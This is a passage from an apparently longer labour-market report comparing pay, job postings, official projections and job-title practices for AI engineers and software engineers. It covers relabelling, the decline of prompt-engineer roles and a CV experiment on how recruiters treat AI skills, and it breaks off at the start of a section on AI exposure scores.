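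Ravio's and Carta's findings may differ because Ravio covers all kinds of staff in Europe, while Carta compares a single specialism among startups. A company that doesn't otherwise work on AI may have to pay well to attract its few AI engineers, even if it pays everyone else modestly. Dowd and Neville instead think the reason is that AI-native startups will pay a great deal for a true specialist but not much for an average engineer.

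An engineer at Google who moves to a machine learning team at the same level should expect a pay rise of a few percent. An engineer at a small company who used machine learning experience to get into Google would gain far more, but could also have got that rise by joining Google as a software engineer. The full difference, including the employer effect, can be credited to the title only if the title was the reason the better-paying company made an offer. These datasets can't show whether it was, because none of them follows people from one job to the next.

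### Official median wages

Official wage figures don't separate workers by employer or level. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives a median wage of $135,980 for software developers in May 2025. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages* gives $120,230 for data scientists, 12% less. Computer and information research scientists had a median of $140,300, 3% more than software developers.

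The pay gap between data scientists and software developers is widest at the bottom of the pay range. The lowest-paid tenth earned up to $67,240 among data scientists and $82,460 among software developers, a difference of 18%. At the top the difference was 7%, with the best-paid tenth starting at $199,130 for data scientists and $214,670 for software developers. One would expect this pattern if the data scientist category mixes highly paid machine learning specialists with people who do routine analysis. MobiusEngine's low median pay for data analysts is consistent with that, although MobiusEngine groups jobs by title and the government groups them by duties.

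Pay also varies by type of employer in the official data. Software developers who worked for software publishers had a median of $164,550, while those in computer systems design, a category that includes many consulting and outsourcing companies, had a median of $132,050. This 25% gap within a single occupation is as large as the one MobiusEngine reported between its newer AI titles and software developers as a whole.

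These wages also leave out some compensation. According to the technical note in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the survey counts base pay, commissions and production bonuses (those tied to output) but excludes other bonuses. The note doesn't mention share awards. At companies that pay largely in shares, the official figure could be far below what engineers receive.

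The survey is also slow to reflect changes in pay. The May 2025 estimates combine six rounds of responses collected between November 2022 and May 2025, with the older wages adjusted to May 2025 levels. About two-thirds of employers responded, and the Bureau used data from similar employers to fill in the rest. These methods produce reliable figures for a large occupation with stable pay, but a sudden rise in AI engineers' pay would take years to show up in full, even if AI engineers had their own category.

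### Pay at frontier labs

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, pay on a different scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent an average of $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. That would be about $1.28 million per employee over a full year. The monthly figure comes from the company's updated prospectus, the document it has to publish before selling shares to the public.

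That figure is an average cost to the company, so it doesn't show what a typical employee earns. A few very large share awards can raise the average a lot without changing the median. It also covers all staff, including those in sales, law and recruitment. It is good evidence that Anthropic spends a great deal per employee, but it doesn't show how the pay of its machine learning engineers compares with that of its software engineers.

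OpenAI's British company had similar costs. Its accounts show total staff costs of £258 million in 2025 for an average of 110 employees (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). The average of £2.3 million per employee was more than double the 2024 figure of about £1.1 million. *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (Eastmoney, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same accounts, puts wages and salaries at about £794,000 per employee and share awards at nearly two-thirds of total staff costs.

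Even without the shares, £794,000 is ten times the median salary Ravio found for a mid-level AI engineer in the UK. The London office includes government affairs, sales and marketing staff as well as researchers, but Eastmoney reports that the largest packages went mainly to top researchers working on the newest models. Staff may not be able to spend the value of their share awards, which depends on when they receive the shares, what the company is worth and whether anyone will buy them.

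Levels.fyi also compared recruiters' pay at OpenAI, which could help separate the employer's effect on pay from the job's. But it had data on only seven people, too few to support a conclusion.

The largest packages go to a few researchers. Kabir reports that one researcher left Meta in September 2026, a year after being hired with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Companies usually pay such packages over several years, and only if the person stays, so the person can end up receiving much less than the headline figure.

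Few engineers work in this market. Anthropic's quarterly bill of $1.7 billion implies about 5,300 employees, while the United States has about 1.7 million software developers. At ordinary companies, researchers also earn more than engineers, but by much less. Pave found that AI engineers earned about 19.9% less than AI research scientists, which means the scientists earned about 25% more.

The labs still affect pay elsewhere because other companies recruit from the same pool. One pay manager told Ravio that their biggest challenge was keeping up with salaries and share awards at frontier labs and large technology companies. Companies that lose candidates to the labs have to raise their offers or settle for less experienced engineers. This may be one reason late-stage startups are much more likely than listed companies to pay extra for AI engineers.

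## Vacancies for AI titles and for software engineers

Vacancies for AI-titled jobs are growing much faster than vacancies for software engineers, but there are still far more software engineering jobs. A rough estimate from US data is ten ordinary software postings for every one with AI in the title.

The claim that AI jobs are in higher demand could mean that vacancies are growing faster, that there are more of them, or that employers struggle to fill them, which depends on how many people apply. There is plenty of evidence on growth, less on the number of vacancies and very little on applicants.

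### How a postings index works

Most of the evidence on growth comes from the job site Indeed, which publishes an index that tracks changes in the number of postings without giving the number itself. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes the index in its economic database, FRED, where *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026) describes how Indeed calculates it.

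Indeed sets its index of job postings to 100 on 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic. If a site had 50,000 software postings that day and 36,000 now, its index would be 72, meaning 28% fewer postings. Each daily figure is an average of the latest seven days, so one quiet day, such as a Sunday, has little effect on the index.

Indeed also adjusts for the time of year, using the seasonal pattern from 2017 to 2019. Employers usually post the most jobs in March and the fewest in December, according to MobiusEngine's *What job postings say about work* (2026), so an unadjusted index would seem to show a hiring slump every winter. If employers' hiring calendars have changed since 2019, some of the seasonal swing will still be in the index.

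CIO Dive, a technology news site, reported Indeed figures from 2025 in which postings for AI/ML engineers had grown by 334% since the start of 2020, while those for software developers had fallen by nearly 49%. These percentages don't show which job has more postings, and growth from a small base can look like enormous demand. For example, if there had been 1,000 AI/ML engineer postings and 100,000 software developer postings in 2020, there would be 4,340 and about 51,000 by 2025, so software developers would still have nearly twelve times as many.

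Postings for a new title grow especially fast because few employers used it at the start. Postings for machine learning engineers, who do very similar work to AI/ML engineers, rose by only about 60% over the same period. If there were 5,000 postings for machine learning engineers in 2020, postings for the two titles combined would have grown by 106%, less than a third of the headline figure.

### The rebound in software postings

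Anthropic launched Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, on 24 February 2025. Between then and June 2026, US software job postings rose by almost 15%, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%, according to Indeed's research group, Hiring Lab. But software postings were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level, while postings for all jobs were close to theirs.

The size of the rebound depends heavily on the starting date. FRED gives an index of 66.04 for 7 February 2025, and Indeed's 15% rise implies about 63 for 24 February, so starting two and a half weeks earlier would cut the rise to about 10%. Starting in 2022 would change the comparison much more, because *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025), from the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reported that software postings had more than doubled by then.

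| Starting point | Software index | Change by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2020 | 100 | 27.5% lower |
| 2022 peak | Over 200 | At least 63% lower |
| 7 February 2025 | 66 | 10% higher |
| 24 February 2025 | About 63 | 15% higher |

Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and postings with AI in the title accounted for 37%. These shares overlap because a posting for a senior AI engineer counts towards both (Tech Times UK, *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?*, 2026).

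Burleigh (2026), in *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI are seeing...*, reported that software postings in April 2026 were 14% higher than a year earlier. If AI titles supplied 37% of that growth, they added about 5 percentage points and other software jobs added about 9. Postings for all jobs fell by 3.7% in the year to June 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026).

Relabelling, which means giving an existing job an AI title without much change in the work, could affect this split. An employer that advertises for an "AI software engineer" instead of a "software engineer" moves a vacancy from one group to the other. That would make demand look stronger for AI titles and weaker for ordinary ones, but it wouldn't change the 14% total.

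By autumn 2026 the software rebound seemed to have slowed. Poleg's *Software development job postings vs. all jobs* charted Indeed's data up to 14 August and still found software hiring much weaker than the overall market. News reports in October repeated the 27.5% figure, which is for June.

More recent evidence comes from TrueUp, which tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses TrueUp's data to show that open engineering roles grew by 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% in the past year. There were fewer open roles in November than in March. TrueUp leaves out banks, retailers and other employers that also hire software engineers, so its figures could have stalled while Indeed's kept rising.

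The wider US job market had 7.7 million openings in October, the most since May 2024, according to Inside INdiana Business' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most since 2024* (2026). Openings for technology recruiters have risen by nearly 300% since mid-2023, which Rachitsky thinks may be an early sign of a recovery in engineering hiring. But Rachitsky found that most of the growth in technology jobs was outside software, so many of those recruiters may be hiring people other than engineers.

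### AI exposure and the change of direction

Indeed Hiring Lab also compared each occupation's exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, with the change in its US postings. Between May 2022 and May 2026, postings fell most in the occupations with the highest exposure, including software development. Between May 2025 and May 2026, the relationship reversed, and postings generally recovered most in the more exposed occupations.

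Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that AI may be shifting from destroying jobs to creating them. This is plausible for software. If coding agents make each engineer more productive, companies may find more projects worth paying for and hire people to supervise the work. The rebound began around the time these agents became widely available, and AI-titled jobs made up a good part of it. Software's share of postings also rose in most of the large economies Indeed studied, most consistently in English-speaking ones, where people tend to use AI more.

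The boom and bust in software hiring could produce the same reversal without any effect from AI. Suppose nursing has low exposure and its index stays at 110, while the software index goes from 200 in 2022 to 63 in 2025 and 72.5 in 2026. By 2026, software, the exposed occupation, has lost the most postings since 2022 but gained the most since 2025. Both results would follow if companies had hired too many engineers during the pandemic, cut back too far and then partly reversed the cuts.

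According to Indeed Hiring Lab, vacancies in occupations exposed to AI were already falling before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so ChatGPT can't have started the decline. Brendon Bernard, an Indeed economist quoted by CIO Dive, gave two possible explanations for the slump in technology hiring. It could be the aftermath of the earlier hiring boom, made worse by a weaker economy, or AI could have reduced employers' interest in new staff. Indeed's comparison doesn't control for the first explanation.

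The international evidence doesn't settle it either. Software's share of postings kept falling in Germany, although employers there could buy the same coding agents. Slower adoption or a weaker economy might explain that. A better test would compare similar companies that started using coding agents at different times to see whether their software hiring changed soon afterwards.

MobiusEngine's figures cast doubt on the reversal itself. They cover US postings on employers' own career sites from March to July in 2025 and 2026. The seven groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell from 31.2% of postings to 28.3%, while the seven least exposed rose from 47.2% to 51.1%. MobiusEngine also found that total postings fell by 6%, so the number of postings in the most exposed groups must have fallen by about 15%.

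The two results may differ because MobiusEngine added up all the postings in each group, so a fall in a few large occupations could outweigh gains in many small ones. The two companies also collect postings from different places and may rate exposure differently. Neither result is much evidence about AI-titled jobs, because exposure scores are based on an occupation's tasks and are the same for all software developers, whatever their titles.

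### Postings that mention AI

At the end of 2025, US technology postings that mentioned AI were about 45% above their February 2020 level, while technology postings overall were 34% below theirs, according to another analysis by Indeed Hiring Lab. The AI group is much broader than jobs with AI titles, because Indeed counted any posting with a keyword such as "machine learning", "data science" or "large language models". Even so, people often cite the gap as evidence of demand for AI engineers.

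Growth in this group was also small compared with the losses elsewhere. If 10 out of every 100 technology postings had mentioned AI in February 2020, that number would have risen to 14.5 by the end of 2025, while the other 90 would have fallen to 51.5. Technology would have lost more than eight postings that didn't mention AI for every one it gained that did.

Some of the gain must also come from changes in wording. An employer who adds a line about AI tools to an old advert moves it into the growing group without creating a job. Burleigh reported that more than 47% of software postings mentioned AI in April 2026, so a mention of AI no longer identifies specialist jobs. Across all US job postings, the share reached 5.4% that month, up from 4.2% in December, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026).

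Demand for AI skills has fallen sharply before. The number of postings mentioning AI almost tripled between February 2020 and March 2022, then quickly fell back in line with postings overall. It began to pull ahead again in late 2023, and at the end of 2025 was 134% above the February 2020 level but still below the 2022 peak. Someone who began retraining in machine learning at that peak could have finished the course in a much worse market.

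Vacancies don't necessarily grow in fields that use a lot of AI either. In December 2025, 45% of postings in data and analytics mentioned AI, the highest share of any sector Indeed studied. Yet the sector's postings had fallen by 13% in the year to October, according to CIO Dive.

PwC found a similar gap in growth worldwide. Postings that asked for AI skills grew by 69%, compared with 9% for all jobs, according to its press release *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026). The release doesn't give the period for the 69%, so it is hard to compare with Indeed's figures.

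The small base matters here too. PwC's UK report found that 2.2% of British jobs called for AI skills. If the worldwide share started at 2%, then for every 1,000 initial postings, those calling for AI skills would have grown from 20 to 34 and the others from 980 to 1,056. The others would have supplied 76 of the 90 extra postings, despite growing much more slowly.

### How many vacancies each group has

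Indeed's analysis gives AI titles' share of the growth in software postings but not their share of all software postings, which can be estimated from the growth figures. If there were 100 software postings in May 2025, 14% growth would bring the total to 114 a year later, with AI titles supplying about 5.2 of the extra 14. Even if no posting had AI in its title at the start, at least 4.5% did by May 2026 (5.2 out of 114). The share can't be much above 47%, because only 47% of postings mentioned AI anywhere in the advert.

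To narrow this down, one has to guess how fast AI titles grew:

| Growth in AI-titled postings over the year | Share of software postings, May 2025 | Share of software postings, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| 100% | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| 200% | 2.6% | 6.8% |

A doubling of AI-titled postings seems a reasonable middle case, since PwC reports almost twice as many AI jobs as in 2024. It implies about ten ordinary software postings for every AI-titled one. Faster growth in AI titles would imply fewer of them now, because their contribution to the change in total postings is fixed. The estimate leaves out any AI-titled jobs that Indeed files under other sectors, such as data and analytics, so the true number of AI-titled vacancies is probably somewhat higher.

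Data on employers also suggest that AI titles are still uncommon. The share of companies in Pave's data with an AI engineer tripled in the three years to January 2026, but only to 8.4%. This share doesn't measure how many AI engineers each company employs or wants to hire.

Postings can also overstate how many people get jobs. Rachitsky estimated from Live Data Technologies' job-change records that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026. That is less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000, and hiring has fallen every year since. If AI titles made up the same share of hires as of postings, 7% to 14%, companies hired roughly 8,000 to 15,000 people into AI-titled software jobs and about 100,000 into ordinary ones.

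Since January 2024, engineering openings worldwide have risen by 44%, while engineering hires in the United States have fallen by 17%. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to find. But companies may instead be adding jobs in other countries, leaving adverts up for longer, becoming choosier or advertising jobs they don't intend to fill. These would affect an engineer looking for work very differently from a shortage of engineers.

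### Official projections to 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment ten years ahead for each occupation. Since AI titles have no separate occupation code, the closest comparison is between software developers and data scientists.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' newest *Fastest growing occupations*, from August 2026, covers 2025 to 2035 and ranks data scientists third, behind nurse practitioners and solar panel installers. In July, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) was still using the previous edition, which covers 2024 to 2034. The table compares the two editions.

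| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Growth, 2025–35 | Jobs added, 2025–35 | Growth, 2024–34 | Jobs added, 2024–34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,717,800 | 10% | 174,700 | 15.8% | 267,700 |
| Data scientists | 275,600 | 34.6% | 95,400 | 33.5% | 82,500 |
| Computer and information research scientists | 38,600 | 21.8% | 8,400 | 19.7% | 7,900 |

Data scientists are projected to grow more than three times as fast as software developers, but to add only about half as many jobs. The gap in projected new jobs is narrowing, as the Bureau cut its projection for software developers by 35% in one year and raised the one for data scientists by 16%. The cut might reflect weak hiring since 2022, the effects of AI or both.

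Growth accounts for only a small part of job openings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 106,100 openings a year for software developers and testers, but only about 18,500 of them come from growth. The rest, roughly five in six, come from people who retire or move to another occupation, so a large occupation has plenty of openings even when it grows slowly. In the previous edition, the Bureau expected about 23,400 openings a year for data scientists, less than a quarter of the figure for developers and testers.

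These projections are weakest on how AI will affect the jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will keep improving at its historical rate, and adjusts for AI only where there is convincing evidence of a lasting change. The Bureau says that if progress is much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". Software development is already changing quickly. Tech Times UK reports that AI agents were involved in one in three proposed code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier.

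The Bureau also assumes full employment in 2035, so its projections can't show AI leaving large numbers of people without work. They are a reasonable guide to the relative size of the two occupations, but poor evidence that either is safe from automation.

### Competition for each vacancy

A job seeker's chances depend on the number of applicants as well as the number of vacancies. If 10 AI engineer jobs attract 2,000 applicants and 100 software engineer jobs attract 10,000, the AI jobs are twice as hard to get, even if their number has doubled from 5 the year before.

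MobiusEngine, using official data, reports that the US had 0.90 unemployed people per job opening in September 2026, down from 1.10 a year earlier. But this figure covers the whole economy and leaves out people who apply while they have a job. Indeed's and TrueUp's figures don't count applicants by title, so they can't show whether AI engineers face less competition than software engineers.

Pay is indirect evidence of how scarce AI engineers are. If employers were competing for a small number of qualified AI engineers, they would probably have to pay them much more than other engineers. Some do, especially for the most experienced specialists. But Pave found almost no difference in base salary between AI engineers and software engineers at the same level, and the gap within Google, Meta and Nvidia was only a few percent. That suggests most employers can find the AI engineers they need, either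 by hiring them or by moving their own software engineers into the role.

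## What employers mean by an AI title

Employers decide what to call their jobs. When a company makes a software engineer an AI engineer, it may change the person's work, the title or both. A rise in the number of AI titles is evidence of demand for AI work only if the duties change too.

Some titles are a good guide to the work. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) matched the tasks in 752.6 million Chinese job adverts to a standard list. Adverts for Java developers listed nearly the same tasks at every level of experience, while adverts for accountants varied much more. Basic bookkeeping made up 68% of the tasks in the worst-paid accounting jobs and 49% in the best-paid, which involved more compliance work and data analysis.

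Employers seem to use the title "AI engineer" for different jobs. Meesters and colleagues studied 367 Dutch adverts for AI engineers from 2018 to 2021 and found three: one mainly building models, one mainly writing software, and one doing both. Vu and Oppenlaender (2025), who describe that study in *Prompt Engineer*, left AI engineers out of their own comparison of job titles for this reason.

### Relabelling

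Suppose employers post 100 software adverts and 20 AI adverts one year. The next year they post the same 120 jobs but rename 15 of the software ones "AI software engineer".

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software adverts | 100 | 85 | 15% lower |
| AI adverts | 20 | 35 | 75% higher |
| All adverts | 120 | 120 | None |

Employers want exactly the same work as before, although the first two rows, read alone, look like an AI boom and a software slump.

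Relabelling can also change average pay without changing anyone's salary. Suppose the software jobs pay $130,000 on average, the AI jobs $170,000 and the 15 renamed jobs $150,000. Renaming them lowers the AI average to about $161,400, because they pay less than the other AI jobs. It also lowers the software average to about $126,500, because they paid more than the other software jobs. The premium for AI jobs falls from 31% to 28%. Relabelling could explain some of the recent narrowing in the pay gap between AI and software engineers.

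Companies rename jobs on a large scale. Fortune (2026) reported that the consulting firm Deloitte planned to replace its general titles with more specific ones, so that a senior consultant might become a "Software Engineer III". According to a presentation on the change, the day-to-day work and the firm's approach to pay would stay the same. A count of Deloitte's software engineers by title would therefore jump suddenly without any change in the work.

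Employers may also rename a job to raise its status. In 2011 the software company Palantir gave the engineers who installed its products for customers the title "forward-deployed engineer". In *Forward-deployed Job Titles*, a post for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Hollands (2026) argues that these engineers had been undervalued and that the new title helped change that. Some salary comparisons now count forward-deployed engineers as an AI title, although the job is older than today's language models.

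A job title can also stay the same while the work changes. According to Slashdot's *Several Meta Employees Have Started Calling Themselves 'AI Builders'*, one product manager at Meta now builds software with AI full-time and uses the title "AI Builder" on LinkedIn, but Meta's internal systems still list them as a product manager. Many AI labs give staff the single title "member of technical staff", as Dunham (2026) describes in *AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?* A search for AI titles would miss these employees, who include some of the best-paid AI specialists.

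These are individual cases, so they don't show how many of the new AI engineer jobs are old jobs under a new name. To find out, someone would have to compare the duties in an employer's adverts before and after it changed the title.

### AI in the titles of other jobs

Indeed Hiring Lab counted how many kinds of job now have AI in their titles. It grouped similar adverts under a standard title, so "Applied AI Engineer" and "AI Engineer – Urgently Needed" both became "AI Engineer". It then counted a standard title if at least five adverts in a quarter included "AI", "GenAI", "AGI" or "artificial intelligence" in the employer's own wording.

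In the United States, the count fell from 264 in early 2022 to 159 in early 2023, then rose to 822 in early 2026, about one in twelve titles. Indeed found the same pattern on a smaller scale in Europe.

| Country | Titles with AI, early 2026 | Share of all titles | Outside technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 822 | 8.3% | 63% |
| Germany | 288 | 4.2% | 59% |
| United Kingdom | 160 | 2.7% | 54% |
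| France | 138 | 3.3% | 54% |
| Netherlands | 84 | 2.2% | 58% |
| Spain | 81 | 2.3% | 36% |

Many of the American titles belong to jobs that have existed for decades. Indeed's examples include "Physical Therapist (AI Documentation)" and "Real Estate Agent – AI Lead System Included". The physical therapist presumably still treats patients and uses AI to write up the notes. Other adverts were for people who advise companies on using AI, produce training data for models, or teach colleagues to use AI tools.

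Indeed's count measures how widely employers use the term, not how many AI jobs there are. A title with five AI adverts counts the same as one with 5,000, so most AI-titled vacancies could be in technology even though most AI titles are not. The five-advert minimum can also exaggerate growth. If 100 kinds of job each went from four AI adverts to five, the count would rise by 100, while adverts for those jobs would rise by only a quarter. The search terms leave out "machine learning", so a machine learning engineer counts only if the employer also puts AI in the title.

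Indeed argues that employers put AI in a job title deliberately, which probably means AI is central to the job. But it also suggests that some do so to look innovative to applicants.

The main text of an advert is a weaker guide than its title. In an earlier study, Indeed Hiring Lab used software to group several hundred thousand US postings that mentioned AI, from July 2024 to June 2025, by the words around each mention. It put 52% in a group about building AI or using it directly. In another 14%, the employer was describing AI tools that it used to recruit people. Most mentions of AI in restaurant adverts were of this kind, including 95% of those in food preparation roles.

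About a quarter of the postings gave little idea of what the AI was for. Some only described the employer as "an AI-first company" or asked for "familiarity with AI". Cory Stahle, an economist at Indeed, told Axios that many employers "don't necessarily know what they want to do with AI" (*The labor market's surprising bright spot*).

The study covered mentions of AI anywhere in an advert, not just in the job title, so its result doesn't mean that a quarter of AI engineer jobs are empty labels. Software jobs were among those where a mention most often referred to building or using AI. The quarter is also a leftover group of postings that didn't fit any of the study's themes, and some of them may describe a real but unusual use of AI.

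### Whether AI engineers and software engineers are merging

Pave thinks AI engineering may be the next stage of software engineering rather than a new kind of job. As evidence, it reports that AI engineers and software engineers at the same level now get nearly equal base pay, and that many companies are changing what they expect of software engineers instead of creating separate AI jobs.

Andrew Wheeler, who hires AI engineers at the healthcare company Gainwell, writes in *The tech skills AI engineers need* (2026) that the job involves very little model training and consists mostly of connecting language models to products. A common task is to have a model read a PDF and put the information in a spreadsheet. The engineer has to decide whether to send the model images or text, whether to split long documents, and which model is accurate enough for its price. Most of this is software engineering,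 although checking the model's accuracy is closer to data science.

Employers also seem to give new AI work to engineers they already have. In *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, Hatton and Lowney counted more than 86,000 postings in 2025 that mentioned skills for working with AI agents, language models that carry out multi-step tasks. Mentions of these skills had risen by more than 280% in a year. Yet hardly any of the postings had a new title such as "AI orchestrator". Most were for software developers, machine learning engineers and other existing engineering jobs. In the first quarter of 2026, occupations that specialise in AI accounted for only 7% of the demand for AI skills in job postings.

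Nearly half of software postings on Indeed already mention AI. If that share keeps rising, it will soon be hard to tell AI engineer postings from software engineer postings by the skills they list.

Equal pay is weaker evidence that the jobs are the same, because two quite different jobs can pay the same. Pave's figures show more companies employing AI engineers each year, so the title isn't disappearing yet. Pave notes that employers advertising for AI engineers still expect more work with product and design teams, and more judgement about when AI is the right tool for a problem, than those advertising for software engineers.

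Levels.fyi thinks the pay premium for machine learning engineers, by contrast, reflects a lasting skill. This is plausible because training a model takes knowledge of statistics and practical experience that many software engineers don't have. *Beyond Job Titles* (Cao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence that the work remains distinct. The study used language models to compare 36,081 early-career adverts from LinkedIn, and found significant differences between job titles in how much the adverts dealt with developing machine learning models, building software or reporting on data. But 98% of the adverts were for internships, so the results may not hold for experienced engineers.

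Pave and Levels.fyi could both be right, because they are describing different jobs. Pave writes about engineers who build products on existing models, while Levels.fyi leaves the title "AI Engineer" out of its figures. The evidence that AI jobs are merging with software engineering is fairly strong for AI engineers and much weaker for machine learning engineers. Even for machine learning engineers, the pay premium within Google, Meta and Nvidia is only a few percent, which suggests that large employers don't value the skill much more than other engineering skills at the same level.

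AI engineering could also become established as a separate job. Hatton and Lowney point out that social media was a skill in marketing jobs before "social media manager" became a job of its own. Email was once a valuable skill too, but it never became a separate job because nearly everyone learned to use it.

### What happened to prompt engineers

A prompt is the text a person gives to a language model, and a prompt engineer writes and tests prompts to get better results. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Anthropic advertised for a "prompt engineer & librarian" at $175,000 to $335,000 a year, as Thier (2023) reported in *Someone with a ‘hacker spirit’ can earn over $300,000*. The Los Angeles Times used the top of that range in its headline, *$335,000 pay offered for ‘AI whisperer’ jobs in red-hot market* (2023).

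Other jobs in the same article paid far less. A recruiter at the staffing company Hays said salaries started at £40,000, and the best-paid jobs often went to people with doctorates or founders of AI companies. The work could be simple. Albert Phelps, a history graduate working as a prompt engineer for part of the consulting firm Accenture, described a typical day as writing five prompts and having about 50 exchanges with ChatGPT. Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, already doubted that the skill would stay so valuable for long.

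Job seekers quickly lost interest in the role. Searches for it on Indeed rose from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then fell to between 20 and 30 per million, according to People Matters.

Employers may never have had many vacancies for prompt engineers. Vu and Oppenlaender collected LinkedIn postings from 60 countries on 7 April 2025 for that job and four established ones, including data scientist and machine learning engineer. Only 72 of the 20,662 postings, or 0.35%, were for prompt engineers. Vu and Oppenlaender think this was probably close to the peak, because people still wrote most prompts by hand at the time. Davis (2025) reports in *AI Just Took Over the Hottest Job…in AI* that Indeed had about 3,000 jobs that month with "prompt engineer" somewhere in the title or description, and that the number had stopped growing. Interest in the job clearly collapsed,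 but neither figure has a matching count from 2023, so it is less clear that vacancies did.

Companies weren't planning to create many more prompt engineer jobs either. In a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, reported by the business software news site Salesforce Ben, prompt engineer ranked second to last among the new roles companies were considering.

Much of the prompt engineering work moved into other jobs. In Vu and Oppenlaender's data, adverts for the four established jobs mentioned prompt engineering 285 times, six times as often as the 72 prompt engineer adverts did. In *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing* (Fore, 2025), Indeed economist Allison Shrivastava says prompt engineering is still a useful skill, "but it’s not an entire title". Shrivastava has seen employers add it to jobs such as machine learning engineer and automation architect,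 according to TechSpot. Nationwide offers all its staff training in prompt engineering, and its technology chief expects the skill to become "a capability within a job title", according to Salesforce Ben.

Better models have removed some of the work of writing prompts. Jared Spataro, a Microsoft executive whom Davis cites, says newer models understand more of the context and ask questions when a request is unclear, so people no longer need a perfect prompt. AI agents also write and improve many of their own prompts.

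The same could happen to AI engineers. Their work takes more training than writing prompts, so it is harder for an office worker to pick up. But software engineers already have most of that training and could easily take on the work.

### Titles and certificates as signals

Employers can't directly see how good an applicant is, so they rely on signals such as degrees, certificates and past job titles. The economist Michael Spence set out this theory in 1973. A signal is useful to an employer only if it is harder to get for people who lack the ability than for people who have that ability.

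For example, suppose 100 people apply for a job and 30 of them can build products with language models. At first, 20 of those 30 have "AI engineer" on their CVs, along with 5 of the other 70. If an employer interviews only people with the title, 80% of them will have the skill. A few years later, after many companies have relabelled their staff, all 30 have the title and so do 60 of the others. Now only 33% of the people with the title have the skill, hardly better than the 30% the employer would get by ignoring the title.

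Job titles are especially likely to lose their value in this way because employers can hand them out at almost no cost. A certificate at least requires finishing a course, although one from a short online course that anyone can pass isn't much better.

*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* tested how recruiters respond to signals of AI skill on a CV. In August and September 2025, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience, nearly all from the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw 10 to 15 pairs of invented CVs for one of three jobs (office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer) and chose which candidate to interview from each pair, for 22,195 comparisons in total.

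The researchers chose at random whether one CV in each pair listed AI skills and, if so, whether a certificate backed them up. The software engineers' AI skills included debugging code with AI and building language models into applications. All the candidates had degrees or training from ordinary institutions, so a famous university wouldn't influence the choice. In about half the cases, one candidate was also older or less educated than the other.

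If AI skills made no difference, recruiters would choose each of two evenly matched candidates half the time. They chose software engineers who claimed AI skills about 60% of the time, and those with a LinkedIn certificate just over 70% of the time. They chose office assistants with AI skills about 55% to 60% of the time. They chose graphic designers who only claimed AI skills about half the time, and those with certificates somewhat more often. Nearly 44% of the recruiters judging designers expressed negative views of AI skills, compared with 22% of those judging software engineers.

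These percentages show how much AI skills improve a candidate's chances against one rival with an otherwise similar CV. They are not the chances of getting an interview in practice, because an applicant may have hundreds of rivals.

AI skills helped disadvantaged candidates too. Software engineers aged about 60 were chosen over rivals aged about 32 only 38% of the time when neither had AI skills. AI certificates from a company or university raised that to between 44% and 50%.

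In most comparisons, the difference between having an AI certificate and just claiming AI skills was too small to distinguish from chance. Signalling theory predicts that certificates should count for much more, because they take more effort to get. For older software engineers, claiming AI skills raised the odds of an invitation 2.6 times, while the various certificates raised them 1.8 to 2.1 times. Recruiters may not yet be suspicious of such claims.

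How much AI skills help a candidate also depends on who reads the CV. Recruiters who used AI daily or weekly chose software engineers with AI skills nearly 75% of the time. Recruiters who rarely or never used it chose candidates with AI skills little more often than chance.

The recruiters' choices were hypothetical, so picking the wrong person had no consequences for them. In the evenly matched pairs, the rival had no certificate, so part of the benefit of an AI certificate there may come from having any certificate at all. The researchers also cite a field experiment by Firpo and colleagues in which the value of AI skills depended heavily on the context.

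Despite these limits, the experiment is good evidence that AI skills help software engineers get interviews, but it didn't test AI job titles. The CVs differed in the skills they listed and how they described past work, so a software engineer who has done AI work could get this benefit without having had an AI title. To measure the effect of the title, researchers would need to show recruiters CVs that list the same skills and duties and differ only in the title, "AI engineer" or "software engineer".

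## How exposure scores rate these occupations

Economists use exposure scores to estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do. The main scores are high for software occupations. None of them rates AI engineers or machine learning engineers separately, so they provide no evidence that these jobs are safer from automation than ordinary software engineering jobs.

A task counts as exposed whether AI takes it over or only helps the worker finish it sooner, so a high score is not a forecast of job loss.

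### Scores based on tasks

The most widely cited scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study mostly by researchers at OpenAI. They took the 19,265 tasks that O*NET lists for US occupations and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time each one takes without lowering the quality. Each task received one of three ratings:

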